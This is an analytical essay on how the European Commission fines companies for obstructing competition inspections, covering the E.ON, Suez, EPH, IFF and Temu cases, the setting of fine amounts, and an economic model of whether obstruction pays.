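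But the employer stands to gain too, because it would pay the cartel fine. If IFF could have avoided a fine by disowning the deletion, nobody would have been fined, since Regulation 1/2003 does not allow fines on individuals. Companies would then have had less reason to collect their employees' phones at the start of an inspection. The man's seniority also weakens any suggestion that he was uninvolved in the company's affairs, and the Commission counted it against IFF when assessing how serious the offence was.

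On 12 March 2024, the Commission opened separate proceedings against IFF over the deletion. It used a cooperation procedure modelled on cartel settlements, the first time it had used such a procedure for obstruction. IFF acknowledged its liability and accepted a maximum fine on 29 April, before it had received the formal charges. The charges followed on 16 May, and on 24 June the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, half of what it would have imposed without the cooperation.

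The proceedings lasted about 15 weeks, compared with more than 22 months for EPH and EPIA. After their first hearing, those two companies supplied new information about the reopened account, and the Commission then sent them supplementary charges and held a second hearing. They also questioned the value of the signed minutes, but later dropped that objection in court.

The IFF case ended quickly, but it clarifies the law less than the EPH case does. IFF accepted the Commission's view, so no court heard arguments about what would have happened if the messages had been unrecoverable.

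That would have been a harder case. Recovered messages can show whether they concerned the business under investigation. If an employee wipes a chat completely, he can say it was private, and the inspectors may be able to prove that he deleted something but not what it was. In the EPH case the court relied on the companies' concession that the inspection decision covered the diverted mail, and an employee who had wiped his phone would be unlikely to concede the same. The Commission might therefore have a weaker obstruction case against a company whose employee deleted messages thoroughly than against one whose employee did it badly, which would create a perverse incentive to delete thoroughly.

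Deleting a chat from one phone achieves little if inspectors at a competitor's office have another participant's phone. The Commission could also try to treat phones more like sealed rooms, by asking for them in the first minutes and counting any later use as obstruction, whatever the phone contained. The EPH judgment seems to support this, because the court held that loss of exclusive access was enough to establish obstruction. But inspectors can only take control of a phone once they know whose phone they want, and the IFF employee deleted messages after hearing that he was a target and before giving up the device.

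#### National authorities had been there before

*High Cost of Obstruction and Benefits of Cooperation*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes IFF as the first case in which deleted social media messages were both the trigger and the core of the Commission's investigation. National competition authorities had already condemned similar conduct, according to *Deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024), a note by the law firm Clifford Chance. The Dutch authority imposed a fine over deleted WhatsApp messages in 2019, and the Polish authority did so in 2023. A company with offices across the EU therefore had little reason to think that chats were outside the rules merely because the Commission had not yet fined anyone for deleting them.

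The Commission had also punished obstruction by increasing the fine for the cartel itself. It cites its industrial bags, bitumen and professional videotapes cases as examples. Unlike a separate obstruction fine, this increase is possible only if the Commission proves the cartel.

### Better evidence, if somebody looks

Digital evidence can settle questions that the Munich seal left open. E.ON and the Commission argued for years about what the marks on the seal meant, whereas EPH never disputed what the log file showed, and IFF admitted the deletion as soon as the inspectors found it. The log in Prague showed when the access took place, and the minutes recorded who had requested and granted it. In the IFF case, the inspectors knew whose phone they were examining.

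Duration also affected the penalty. The European Commission reasoned that the longer an account stays open or mail is diverted, the greater the risk that somebody tampers with it, and the General Court agreed that the Commission could take duration into account. The Commission treated IFF's deletion offence as instantaneous and added nothing for duration.

Digital obstruction is easy to miss, whereas an inspector can see a damaged seal on walking up to the door. In Prague, the inspectors discovered the reopened account only because one of them tried to log in, and the diversion because they found an inbox with no new mail. Inspectors discovered the deleted messages at IFF with specialised software. The companies did not tell inspectors first in any of the three incidents.

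The General Court reasoned similarly when it upheld EPH's fine. It said that inspectors keep physical control of paper files once they have seized them. But someone can quickly conceal an electronic file even while the inspectors are in the building, so they never know whether the data in front of them are complete. The companies answered that deleted emails are often recoverable and that shredded paper can sometimes be pieced back together. The court accepted this but gave more weight to how easily electronic files can be manipulated.

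The Commission fined companies for digital obstruction in 2012 and 2024, and both fines depended on inspectors noticing something that the company had not told them. We can therefore infer little from the small number of cases about how often companies obstruct inspections this way. Perhaps most companies behave well during inspections, or perhaps inspectors catch only the clumsy ones.

The Commission supplied the seal in Munich, but the log in Prague came from a system that the companies' own IT provider ran. The log counted against the companies, which is a good reason to believe it, and nobody suggested that anyone had altered it. But an administrator who can delete an email may also be able to edit the log that records the deletion, so a clean log from a system the company controls is much weaker evidence of innocence than an incriminating log is of guilt.

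Forensic copies help with this, but only for systems that the inspectors know about. In a large company, the inspectors depend on somebody to tell them which systems exist, who uses them and where the records are.

### What Temu did or did not tell the inspectors

The newest case concerns the same kind of information and falls under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act against foreign government subsidies that distort competition in the EU. The Commission can also carry out unannounced inspections under this law, and fines for obstruction have the same 1% ceiling.

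From 2 to 5 December 2025, Commission inspectors visited the Dublin premises of WhaleCo Technology, the Irish subsidiary through which the multinational PDD Holdings runs the online marketplace Temu in the EU. The Commission had indications that Temu might have received distorting subsidies and was looking for evidence. On 31 July 2026 it charged PDD and WhaleCo with obstructing the inspection. It did so in a statement of grounds, which serves much the same purpose as a statement of objections in a cartel case.

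The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection* sets out the preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several basic requests. These were for information on how Temu organises and manages its activities in the EU and which IT tools and systems it uses for them, and for specific books and records on those activities. The Commission describes such requests as customary at the start of an inspection, and believes that Temu's failure to provide the information kept the inspectors from potentially relevant sources.

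In Prague, too, inspectors began by asking how the companies were organised and who ran the IT. They could then identify the four accounts they wanted, have them blocked and notice when something went wrong. Without those answers, inspectors don't know whose mailbox to block or which server to copy. If the Commission is right about Dublin, the inspectors never reached the systems in question, so Temu left no deleted file or suspicious log entry for a forensic expert to find.

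Temu denies all of this. In a statement on the charges, Temu (2026) said it had cooperated fully and complied with every request the Commission made during the inspection. It said it would respond after studying the charges, and trusted that the Commission would reconsider. It also "categorically" denied receiving any foreign subsidies that distort the EU market, and said its own operations generate enough cash to pay for its business there. The Straits Times' *Chinese online retailer Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating* (2026), a Reuters report from the day of the charges, gives both sides.

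Only the first of these denials addresses the obstruction charges, which are limited to Temu's behaviour during the four days in Dublin. The subsidy investigation continues separately. Temu could have obstructed the inspection even if it is right about the subsidies, and the Commission's suspicions about subsidies are not evidence that Temu withheld anything from the inspectors.

The public statements by the Commission and Temu contradict each other on whether Temu obstructed the inspection, and neither gives enough detail to settle the matter. The Commission names the subjects of the inspectors' requests but does not quote them or say what Temu replied. Temu says it complied but does not describe what it provided. They may disagree about what happened, or about what counts as complying. For example, an employee might have given a partial answer that the company regarded as complete, or the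 two sides might have understood a request differently.

The best evidence would be a record, made at the time, of what the inspectors asked and how Temu answered. In Prague, signed minutes provided this record, and the companies had several days to correct them. If the inspectors in Dublin kept similar minutes, the case may largely depend on how precise those minutes are.

Even with good minutes, a missing answer is harder to judge than a deleted message, because the employee may simply not know the answer. A local office, for example, might know little about systems that colleagues run in another country. Temu has not used this defence in public, and it would be hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it complied with every request, but another company could well use it.

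The EPH judgment partly answers this question. The General Court held that a company must, on request, hand over documents in its possession that relate to the investigation, even if the Commission could use them to prove an infringement. It also held that the companies had to organise their own compliance once an authorised person had received the decision. Since any fine falls on the whole undertaking, the Commission could argue that the group's knowledge matters, rather than that of the people in the Dublin office. Otherwise, a group could protect itself by keeping its local staff ignorant.

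The EPH judgment is a helpful precedent for the Commission, but it doesn't decide the Temu case. EPH had received a specific technical instruction, carried it out and then undone it, whereas Temu is accused of failing to give information in the first place. The court did not have to decide in 2014 how much a company must find out and explain within a few days. The Commission also charged Temu under a different regulation, although its duty to submit to inspections is worded much like the one in Regulation 1/2003.

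If Temu did withhold information, it may still have it, and the Commission could press for it using the periodic penalty payments that the Foreign Subsidies Regulation also allows. But these could not restore the surprise of the inspection. Inspectors who receive an organisation chart eight months late may learn which mailboxes they should have blocked in December, but not what was in them at the time.

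The press had reported no decision on the obstruction charges by early December 2026. Temu had two other cases with EU authorities that year, neither of which concerned the inspection in Dublin. In May the Commission fined Temu €200 million for doing too little to stop the sale of illegal products, according to The Straits Times. In November Temu promised national consumer authorities that it would end practices such as fake discounts and pressure selling, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026).

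## How does the Commission set the amount of an obstruction fine?

If the Commission concludes that Temu obstructed the Dublin inspection, it can fine the company up to 1% of turnover. It has never published a method for setting the amount, so the best guide is the fines it imposed on E.ON, Suez, EPH and IFF.

### Four fines and a distant ceiling

When the European Commission fined IFF, it stated each of the four fines as a percentage of total turnover. Dividing a fine by its percentage gives the company's turnover, and 1% of that turnover is the maximum fine the company could have received.

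| Company | Conduct | Fine | Share of total turnover | Maximum possible fine | Reduction for cooperation | Months from inspection to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON | Broken seal, at least negligent | €38 million | 0.14% | about €270 million | None | 20 |
| Suez | Broken seal, admitted | €8 million | 0.065% | about €120 million | Some, amount not stated | 13 |
| EPH | Mailbox reopened by negligence, email diverted on purpose | €2.5 million | 0.25% | €9.9 million | Some, amount not stated | 28 |
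| IFF | WhatsApp messages deleted on purpose | €15.9 million | 0.15% (0.3% before the reduction) | about €106 million | 50% | 15 |

All four companies paid about a quarter of the maximum fine or less. E.ON and IFF each paid roughly a seventh, and Suez paid about a fifteenth. Together, the four paid €64.4 million out of a possible total of about €500 million.

IFF's 0.3% starting point is the highest percentage of the four, although the law firm Cuatrecasas' *European Commission fines IF&F for obstructing inspection* (2024) points out that its fine was not the largest in euros. EPH, by far the smallest company, paid nearly four times the share of its turnover that Suez paid.

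The percentages also seem to rise with blame, from the breach that Suez called inadvertent to the deliberate deletion at IFF. I would not rely on this ranking, because there are only four cases and the discount differs in each. If Suez's fine was halved, as IFF's was, it was 0.13% before the discount, almost the same as E.ON's.

### What makes a fine larger or smaller

Regulation 1/2003 lists two factors, gravity and duration, and most of the argument is about gravity. In IFF's case, the European Commission considered the nature of the offence, whether it was intentional, what type of information the employee had deleted and what position he held. The Commission also counted it against IFF that the inspectors had to discover the deletion themselves.

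The Commission treats handing over incomplete or altered records as "very serious" by nature, and the courts take much the same view of a broken seal. If every case is serious, seriousness can't explain why one company pays 0.065% and another 0.3%. Intent probably explains more. In its EPH decision, the Commission said the negligence behind one of the two incidents did not make the offence less serious. But when EPH complained that it had paid a higher percentage than E.ON, the General Court pointed out that EPH had committed two separate acts, one of them deliberate.

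EPH also asked for a lower fine because it was small, newly formed and did little business across borders. It disputed the Commission's figure of 6.9% for its share of electricity production, citing its 1.7% share of installed capacity, which is a different measure. The court replied that the 1% ceiling already accounts for size. This is only partly convincing, because a ceiling limits the fine without determining it. A small company gets a proportionate fine only if the Commission sets the fine itself as a percentage of turnover, as it evidently did with IFF.

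The court also rejected the argument that EPH knew too little about competition law. The inspectors had told the company about its duties and its right to a lawyer, and specialist outside lawyers were on the premises from the afternoon of the second day. The lawyers arrived too late to prevent either incident, but the diversion continued until the third day, while they were there.

#### A discount for being first

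The Commission lowered E.ON's fine because the case was the first of its kind, but its explanation, as reprinted by EUbusiness, does not include the size of the reduction.

EPH made a similar argument, that nobody had been fined before for obstructing a search of electronic files. The General Court rejected it because the explanatory note that EPH received on the first morning described such searches. The Commission also mentioned no discount for novelty in IFF's case. A company that finds a new way to obstruct an inspection should probably not expect a lower fine because the method is new.

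#### A discount for admitting it

Cooperation has had the largest measurable effect. IFF's 50% reduction was worth €15.9 million, as much as the fine it paid.

EPH got less credit because its head of IT explained the incidents only after the inspectors had noticed them, and the companies later questioned the minutes he had signed. The court thought the Commission had given the companies enough credit. It also held that cooperating with the rest of the inspection earns no discount, because the law requires it.

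IFF's 50% reduction was generous compared with the 10% a company gets for settling a cartel case, under the settlement rules on which the Commission modelled its procedure for IFF. IFF also admitted the deletion only after the inspectors had found it. If other companies can expect the same treatment, the fine for those caught is closer to 0.15% of turnover than to 0.3%, at least if they admit everything at once.

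#### The need to deter

The Commission also sets these fines to deter both the company concerned and other companies, and the General Court approved of that in the EPH case.

It is unclear how this aim affects the amount. The Commission published no estimate of the cartel fine that IFF might have avoided by deleting the messages, and it would have had trouble making one in the middle of an investigation. It concluded that 0.3% was "proportionate and deterrent".

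### E.ON's complaint that €38 million was too much

E.ON thought its fine was disproportionate, which in EU law means that it went further than its purpose required. In 2010, the General Court ruled that the fine, about 0.14% of turnover, was not disproportionate to the offence (Agence Europe, *E.ON fine for breaking seal upheld*, 2010).

According to Agence Europe's *Broken seal* (2012), Advocate General Bot objected that the General Court had not used its unlimited jurisdiction, which is its power to replace the Commission's figure with its own.

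Bot wanted the General Court to look at E.ON's financial figures and to distinguish properly between negligence and intent, since the Commission had found only that the breach was "at least negligent". According to Courthouse News, he also thought the court should have considered E.ON's size and global resources to make sure the fine was a sufficient deterrent. This could have hurt E.ON, because the court might have decided that €38 million was too little for a large energy group and raised the fine.

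In its *Judgment in Case C-89/11 P E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not send the case back. It agreed that breaking a seal is particularly serious in itself. It then compared the 0.14% with the 10% the Commission could have imposed if it had proved anti-competitive practices, and concluded that the fine was not excessive given the need for deterrence.

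The comparison with the 10% limit on cartel fines doesn't explain why the Commission chose €38 million rather than €20 million or €100 million. E.ON's maximum fine for a cartel was about €2.7 billion, or 71 times its fine for the broken seal. But the law caps every obstruction fine at a tenth of the maximum cartel fine, so any amount the Commission chose would have looked small beside it, and the court could have approved €270 million by the same reasoning. The comparison is still a good answer to the claim that €38 million was more than deterrence required.

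I think Bot had the better argument about the General Court's role, even if the fine was reasonable. Nobody outside the Commission knew how it had set the amount, and a court that could set a new amount was well placed to ask.

### Should the Commission publish a tariff?

EPH told the General Court that it did not understand how the Commission had calculated its fine. The court held that the Commission did not have to state a starting amount or put a figure on each adjustment, because it had not adopted guidelines for fines of this kind and had explained its reasoning clearly.

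The Commission has to explain less about an obstruction fine if it never publishes a method for setting one, which is slightly uncomfortable. It has published a method for cartel fines. Its 2006 guidelines take a percentage of the company's sales in the affected market and multiply it by the number of years the cartel lasted. They mention obstruction only as a reason to increase a cartel fine. The court was describing the position in 2014, but the Commission's 2024 explanation of the IFF fine does not refer to any guidelines either.

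Because the Commission has no method for setting these fines, they are hard to predict and to challenge. If the Commission had written that E.ON's fine started at 0.2% and fell by 30% for novelty, E.ON could have disputed either number. Instead, it could only argue that the total was too high, which the courts rarely accept.

The Commission has a reasonable case for keeping discretion over the amount. It has had too few cases to develop a detailed tariff, and they range from a broken seal on a door to deleted messages on a phone. It may also want to raise fines if companies start to obstruct inspections more often. In the EPH case, the General Court confirmed that the Commission can raise them at any time within the 1% ceiling, whatever it imposed in the past. This principle dates from a 1983 judgment on cartel fines.

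Publishing the size of fines in advance need not weaken deterrence if the fines are high enough. A company could treat a fixed, low fine for shredding a file as a business expense, but the problem there is mainly that the fine is low. Companies can already read that the Commission has never started above 0.3% of turnover in the cases where it revealed the figure, and their lawyers can work out the rest. If the Commission announced that deliberately destroying documents would normally bring a fine of at least, say, 0.5%, the fine would be predictable and the deterrent would be stronger than it is now.

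So discretion over the exact amount seems justified, but I don't see much benefit in leaving out the starting point and the discounts. The Commission disclosed both for IFF without any obvious harm, and those two numbers were enough to show how large the fine for the offence was and how much the admission reduced it.

### Raising the cartel fine instead

Before the E.ON case, the Commission punished obstruction by increasing the cartel fine. It did this to Sony in the professional videotape cartel and to the Dutch road builder KWS in a cartel over bitumen, the binder in asphalt.

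In November 2007 the Commission raised Sony's fine by 30% because, during an inspection, one employee refused to answer the inspectors' questions and another shredded documents. This increased the fine by €10.89 million, from €36.3 million to €47.19 million. In September 2006 the Commission raised KWS's fine by 10% because it had refused to submit to an inspection, and by another 50% because it had been an instigator and leader of the cartel. The refusal accounted for €1.71 million of KWS's total fine of €27.36 million.

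Both inspections took place in 2002, when Regulation 17 still limited a separate obstruction fine to about €5,000. The Commission could make obstruction noticeably expensive for a large company only by increasing the cartel fine. Separate fines can now be large enough to matter, but the Commission can still increase the cartel fine instead.

A separate fine depends on the company's total turnover, whereas the increase is a percentage of its cartel fine, so which costs the company more depends on the size of the cartel fine. A 30% increase equals a separate fine of 0.3% of turnover when the cartel fine is 1% of turnover, and costs more when the cartel fine is larger. A 10% increase like KWS's would equal the same separate fine if the cartel fine were 3% of turnover.

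The two methods produce very different fines when a conglomerate's cartel covers one small market. Sony's total sales were more than €50 billion a year, and professional videotape was a tiny part of them. The 30% increase in its cartel fine for obstruction came to about 0.02% of its turnover. A separate obstruction fine at the 0.3% starting rate used for IFF would have been more than €150 million.

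For a company that sells little besides the cartelised product, an increase in the cartel fine could easily exceed a separate obstruction fine. Suppose a company with €1 billion in turnover faces a cartel fine of €60 million. A 30% increase for obstruction would add €18 million, while the maximum separate fine would be €10 million. But the 10% ceiling on the cartel fine still applies after the increase, so a company already at that ceiling would pay nothing extra for obstruction.

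The increase also depends on proving the cartel, so a company that destroys the decisive evidence may escape both the cartel fine and the increase. The Commission can impose the separate fine without proving a cartel, and can do so within months, while the cartel investigation continues.

### What false answers on paper have cost

Companies can also mislead the Commission outside inspections, for instance when they ask it to approve a merger. The maximum fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information is also 1% of turnover, so these fines are a useful comparison.

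The largest fine was Facebook's, at €110 million in May 2017, more than E.ON, Suez, EPH and IFF paid together. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. The fine was about 0.44% of Facebook's 2016 revenue of roughly €25 billion, after the Commission took into account that Facebook had admitted the offence.

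General Electric's fine was smaller relative to its size. While seeking approval to buy a maker of wind turbine blades, the company told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from a third party that General Electric was already offering such a turbine to customers, and in April 2019 fined it €52 million, about 0.05% of its turnover of more than €100 billion.

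In May 2021 the Commission fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for concealing a research project during its takeover by Merck. The project was closely connected to a business that had to be sold as a condition of the deal. In October 2026 it fined the Irish building materials group Kingspan €40 million (Law360, *Kingspan Fined €40M Over Misleading EU Merger Info*) for giving false information about its planned purchase of a Slovenian manufacturer. Kingspan had sales of about €8.6 billion in 2024, so the fine was probably between 0.4% and 0.5% of its turnover.

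In 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, a French supplier of artificial turf, and its former parent company €172,000 for an incomplete answer to a written request for information. This is the closest case to an inspection because the Commission was investigating Eurofield under the antitrust rules. The fine was tiny because the companies are small.

Facebook and Kingspan thus seem to have paid a larger share of turnover for misleading statements than IFF would have paid for deliberate deletion without its discount. This is strange, since a deleted message may never come to light, which would seem to call for the higher fine. A false statement often comes to light through the company's later actions, as Facebook's and General Electric's did. False statements in merger cases are still serious, because the Commission has to decide within short deadlines and relies heavily on what the companies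 tell it. The companies also have time to check their answers with their lawyers, unlike an employee who panics when inspectors walk in.

General Electric's case suggests that the Commission also considers the size of the fine in euros when a company is very large. At Facebook's rate, General Electric's fine for one misleading answer about a turbine would have been well over €400 million. If so, the largest companies may face the smallest fines relative to their turnover, even though the maximum fine rises in proportion to turnover.

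### What the planned reform would change

The Commission has been preparing a revision of Regulation 1/2003, mainly because the regulation dates from a time when most evidence was on paper. In its *Call for evidence for an impact assessment*, published in July 2025, the Commission considers preservation orders, inspections that do not depend on entering a building, and a power to summon people for questioning. The document does not propose changing the 1% ceiling or introducing guidelines on obstruction fines, though the Commission says it will consider whether any of its options need further guidance.

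The preservation order matters most for obstruction, because it would let the Commission require that specified records be preserved without carrying out an inspection. If somebody then deleted a chat, the Commission could check whether the order covered it, and would not have to argue about what counts as producing records "in incomplete form".

One drawback of a preservation order is that it alerts the company to the investigation. Somebody willing to delete messages during an inspection would presumably also delete them on receiving a letter, when no forensic experts are in the building. The order would therefore be a poor substitute for a surprise visit to a suspected cartel. It seems more useful for companies that the Commission doesn't intend to inspect, or for protecting records after the inspectors have left.

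The consultation drew 82 submissions, 21 of them from national competition authorities, according to a presentation the European Commission gave to member states in November 2025. The national authorities broadly supported preservation orders, wider inspection powers and compulsory interviews. Companies and their lawyers were more divided. *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*, a review of the responses by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that some saw no need for preservation orders because case law already requires companies to preserve evidence. Others thought an order could be less intrusive than an inspection and would clarify what companies had to keep.

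Most respondents expected preservation orders to be neutral or helpful for legal certainty but to raise costs and administrative burden. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), another law firm's summary, also mentions companies' fears of extra IT costs. Some respondents worried that the threat of sanctions would make companies keep far too much data, and that a company could breach an order while trying in good faith to comply. This is a fair concern if negligence is enough for a fine, as it is for inspections, because a large company may have automatic deletion running in dozens of systems and fail to turn it off in one. For compulsory interviews, respondents wanted fines only for intentional breaches.

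The wider inspection power would let inspectors search a company's data from the Commission's offices, with the company's representatives present. Inspectors would still need the company to tell them which systems it uses, so a company could still obstruct them in the way the Commission alleges Temu did.

The Commission aimed to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 but appears to have missed that target, as there was no sign of one by early December. Its presentation allowed until mid-2027 to consult the European Parliament and until 2028 for the Council to adopt the proposal, so the current rules will probably apply to inspections for at least another year.

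The Commission could impose higher fines without waiting for the reform. It could more than triple the starting rate it used for IFF without exceeding the 1% ceiling, and under the EPH judgment a company could not object merely because earlier offenders had paid less. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb observes in *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* that the Commission has become less willing to overlook procedural missteps.

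## Does obstruction still pay for a firm with something to hide?

When the Commission fined E.ON €38 million in January 2008, Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, acknowledged that some companies might illegally hide evidence to avoid a high fine. She presented the penalty as proof that this "does not pay off". Whether she was right depends on the size of two fines and on three probabilities that even the company and the Commission can only guess.

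### The company's choice

Economists usually approach such questions as Gary Becker did in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from obeying it. The expected cost of a punishment is its size multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so to somebody indifferent to risk, a 50% chance of a €100 million fine is as bad as a certain fine of €50 million. (Becker later recalled thinking about this when he was late for an examination and had to decide whether to park illegally.)

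Now imagine a company that has taken part in a cartel and whose offices the inspectors have just entered. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- p0 is the chance that the Commission proves the infringement if the company does not obstruct the inspection.
- p1 is the chance that the Commission proves it if the company does obstruct.
- S is the fine for the substantive infringement.
- q is the chance that the Commission discovers the obstruction and punishes it.
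- O is the obstruction fine.

If the company lets the inspectors work, it can expect to lose p0 × S. If it obstructs them, it can expect to lose p1 × S from the main case and q × O for the obstruction. Obstruction is therefore cheaper when

(p0 − p1) × S > q × O

The left side is what the company expects to save by making the main fine less likely, and the right side is what it expects to pay for obstructing.

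For the invented company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fines are €1 billion for the cartel and €100 million for obstruction. If the Commission is certain to punish obstruction, obstructing pays when it lowers the chance of proving the cartel by more than 10 percentage points. For example, if shredding a file lowers that chance from 60% to 45%, the company saves an average of €150 million in cartel fines and pays €100 million for obstruction. If the Commission punishes only half of all obstruction, the expected fine for obstruction falls to €50 million, and obstructing pays when it lowers the chance of proof by more than 5 points.

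The Commission rarely imposes both maximum fines, so the ratio between the fines it does impose matters more than the ratio between the maximums. The table shows how much obstruction must reduce the chance of proof for obstruction to pay.

| Cartel fine, share of turnover | Obstruction fine, share of turnover | Reduction needed if punishment is certain | Reduction needed if half of obstruction is punished |
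|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 0.3% | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1% | 0.3% | 30 points | 15 points |
| 1% | 1% | 100 points | 50 points |

The second row combines the maximum cartel fine with the Commission's starting rate for IFF. Such a company would gain by obstructing even if the hidden evidence hardly mattered. In the last row, obstruction cannot pay if the Commission always catches it. So the current fines are weakest against the companies with the most to hide, and quite strong against a conglomerate whose cartel covered one small product.

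Suppose hiding a document lowers the chance of proof by 30 percentage points, and the Commission punishes half of all obstruction. For the invented company facing a €1 billion cartel fine, the obstruction fine would have to reach €600 million, or 6% of turnover, to make hiding the document unprofitable, but the law allows at most 1%.

Raising the cartel fine would make obstruction more attractive, because the company would save more by escaping the fine. The economist Arun Malik made the general point in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that if offenders can take steps to avoid being caught, the best fine for the offence may be lower than the highest possible one.

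### Leniency, damages and reputation

A guilty company's third option is to confess. The European Commission can give full immunity to the first company that reveals a cartel, and later applicants can get up to 50% off their fines. Companies that settle the case get another 10% off.

If the invented company confesses too late for immunity but gets both discounts in full, it pays €400 million instead of €1 billion. If it obstructs and the Commission is certain to punish the obstruction, it pays €100 million plus its expected fine in the main case. Obstruction is then cheaper only if it brings the chance of proof below 30%. With a leniency discount of only 20%, confessing costs €700 million, and obstruction is cheaper if it brings the chance of proof below 60%. A company that can still get immunity pays no fine if it confesses, so obstruction can't lower its fines.

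Leniency also makes obstruction less effective, because the other members of the cartel can confess too. Deleting a conversation with a competitor achieves little if the competitor then gives its copy to the Commission. A company that has broken the law alone, for instance by abusing a dominant position, may hold the only copy of the evidence, so no other company can hand it over in return for a lower fine.

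The threat of an increased cartel fine adds some deterrence. Suppose the Commission always notices obstruction and responds by raising the main fine by 30%, as it did for Sony, instead of imposing a separate obstruction fine. The company then gains only if obstruction cuts the chance of proof by more than about 23%, for example from 60% to below 46%.

Damages claims, by contrast, increase the incentive to obstruct. Customers who overpaid can sue the members of a cartel, and their case is much easier once the Commission has found an infringement, so a company that hides the evidence may escape the damages as well as the fine. If the invented company also faces €500 million in claims, it has €1.5 billion at stake, and obstruction pays if it reduces the chance of proof by about 7 percentage points instead of 10.

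Much of the potential damage to a company's reputation also encourages obstruction, because a company has more reason to conceal a cartel if customers and investors would punish it for taking part. Only the reputational harm from being known as an obstructer deters obstruction, and a company might reasonably expect the public to care less about a broken seal than about years of inflated prices.

#### If the inspectors recover the evidence

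If inspectors who discover a deletion can also recover the data, as they largely did at IFF, the company gains only when the deletion goes unnoticed. If it is caught, it faces the same evidence as before and an obstruction fine.

Suppose the Commission catches 90% of deletions, and the fines for obstruction and for the hidden infringement are both at their maximum. If the deleted messages can't be recovered, the company profits when deletion lowers the chance of proving the infringement by more than 9 percentage points. If inspectors recover everything they notice is missing, an undetected deletion has to lower that chance by more than 90 points, so almost no company has a reason to try. At a detection rate of 50%, the two thresholds are 5 and 10 points.

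Good forensic tools may therefore do more to deter deletion than a larger fine would. But they don't help with a shredded document that has no copy or a server the company never mentioned.

Deletion can even help the inspectors. They can use a gap in a chat history to work out which conversation to look for and whose phone to examine next, so p1 may be higher than p0.

#### Whose choice is it?

Becker's account works best when the same person makes the choice and bears the consequences, which may not be the case in a company. IFF told CosmeticsDesign-Europe that its employee had acted against its legal department's instructions (*IFF fined €15.9m by the EC for “obstructing” antitrust raid*, 2024). If so, the company paid €15.9 million because one employee made a different calculation from its lawyers, who had already decided against obstruction.

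The fine falls on the company, so a larger one could have deterred the employee only by giving IFF a stronger reason to take the phone away sooner. The fine therefore deters obstruction only as well as the company controls its staff in the first minutes of a surprise inspection.

### What happened in the main cases?

The investigations behind the four obstruction fines have all produced outcomes for the companies involved. These outcomes give an idea of how much was at stake, but they don't show what a company intended or gained by obstructing, because nobody knows how the investigation would have ended otherwise.

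#### E.ON: two investigations

The cartel fine E.ON later received probably had little to do with the sealed room. In July 2009 the Commission fined E.ON and the French company GDF Suez €553 million each for sharing gas markets, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON and GDF Suez fined €553 million each for market-sharing* (2009). The agreement went back to letters from 1975, when Ruhrgas, which E.ON later bought, and Gaz de France planned a pipeline to bring Russian gas across Germany. Each promised not to sell gas from it in the other's home market.

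The inspection with the broken seal concerned electricity, according to the Commission's answers in EUbusiness. *Concurrentie*, a statement the European Commission issued at the time, describes the Munich visit as a follow-up to separate energy inspections earlier that month.

The electricity investigation most likely ended in November 2008. The European Commission (2008) was concerned that E.ON was holding back power stations from the German wholesale market to raise prices, and that it favoured its own production affiliate when buying the reserve power that balances the grid. Agence Europe reported that E.ON offered to sell about 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, a fifth of its total, and its extra-high-voltage network. The Commission made the offer binding and closed the investigation. Such a decision does not establish that the company broke the law, and carries no fine unless the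 company later breaks its promises.

So E.ON paid €38 million for the broken seal and nothing for the conduct that the inspectors had probably come to investigate. But the Commission obtained a drastic change in the German electricity market, so the lack of a second fine doesn't show that breaking the seal saved E.ON from one. E.ON might have preferred a fine to selling its network, even though the buyers paid for it. A company deciding whether to obstruct would have to count such remedies as part of S.

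The gas case is still a useful guide to the size of fine a large energy company could expect. If €553 million had been at stake in Munich, a €38 million fine that was sure to be imposed would have made obstruction unprofitable only if obstruction lowered the chance of proof by no more than 7 percentage points. In June 2012 the General Court cut the gas fines to €320 million each, mainly because the Commission had misjudged how long the infringement lasted, according to King & Spalding's *EU General Court Slashes E.ON and GDF Antitrust Fines* (2012). With €320 million at stake, the threshold rises to 12 points. Agence Europe's *General Court reduces fines imposed on E.ON and GDF Suez* (2012) reported that the court otherwise upheld the main points of the decision. A company doing this calculation on the evening of an inspection can't know the amount at stake, S, within a factor of two, even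 if it knows exactly what it did.

#### Suez and EPH: no infringement found

In January 2012, eight months after fining Suez for the broken seal, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Suez, its competitors Veolia and Saur, and their trade association. It suspected them of coordinating on the French water market. In April 2013 it closed the case for lack of evidence.

One would expect this outcome if somebody had removed the decisive file from the sealed office, but also if there had never been a cartel. An agreement among three competitors and their association would probably have left traces in more than one company's offices. The closure is therefore weak evidence of what happened behind the seal. The only fine Suez paid was €8 million for the broken seal, which it said was an accident.

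EPH also escaped any finding of a substantive infringement. The Commission did pursue ČEZ, the dominant Czech electricity company, and accepted binding commitments from it in 2013. EPH's maximum cartel fine would have been about €99 million, so its €2.5 million obstruction fine would have outweighed the benefit of obstruction only if obstruction cut the chance of proof by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. That is a weak deterrent for a company with something to hide, although one of EPH's size would be unlikely to receive the maximum fine.

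#### IFF: a cartel after all

IFF is the only one of the four whose inspection led to a finding that it had broken competition law. On 25 November 2026, the Commission fined IFF, Givaudan and Firmenich €471.9 million in total for a cartel that lasted from March 2019 until the inspectors arrived in March 2023.

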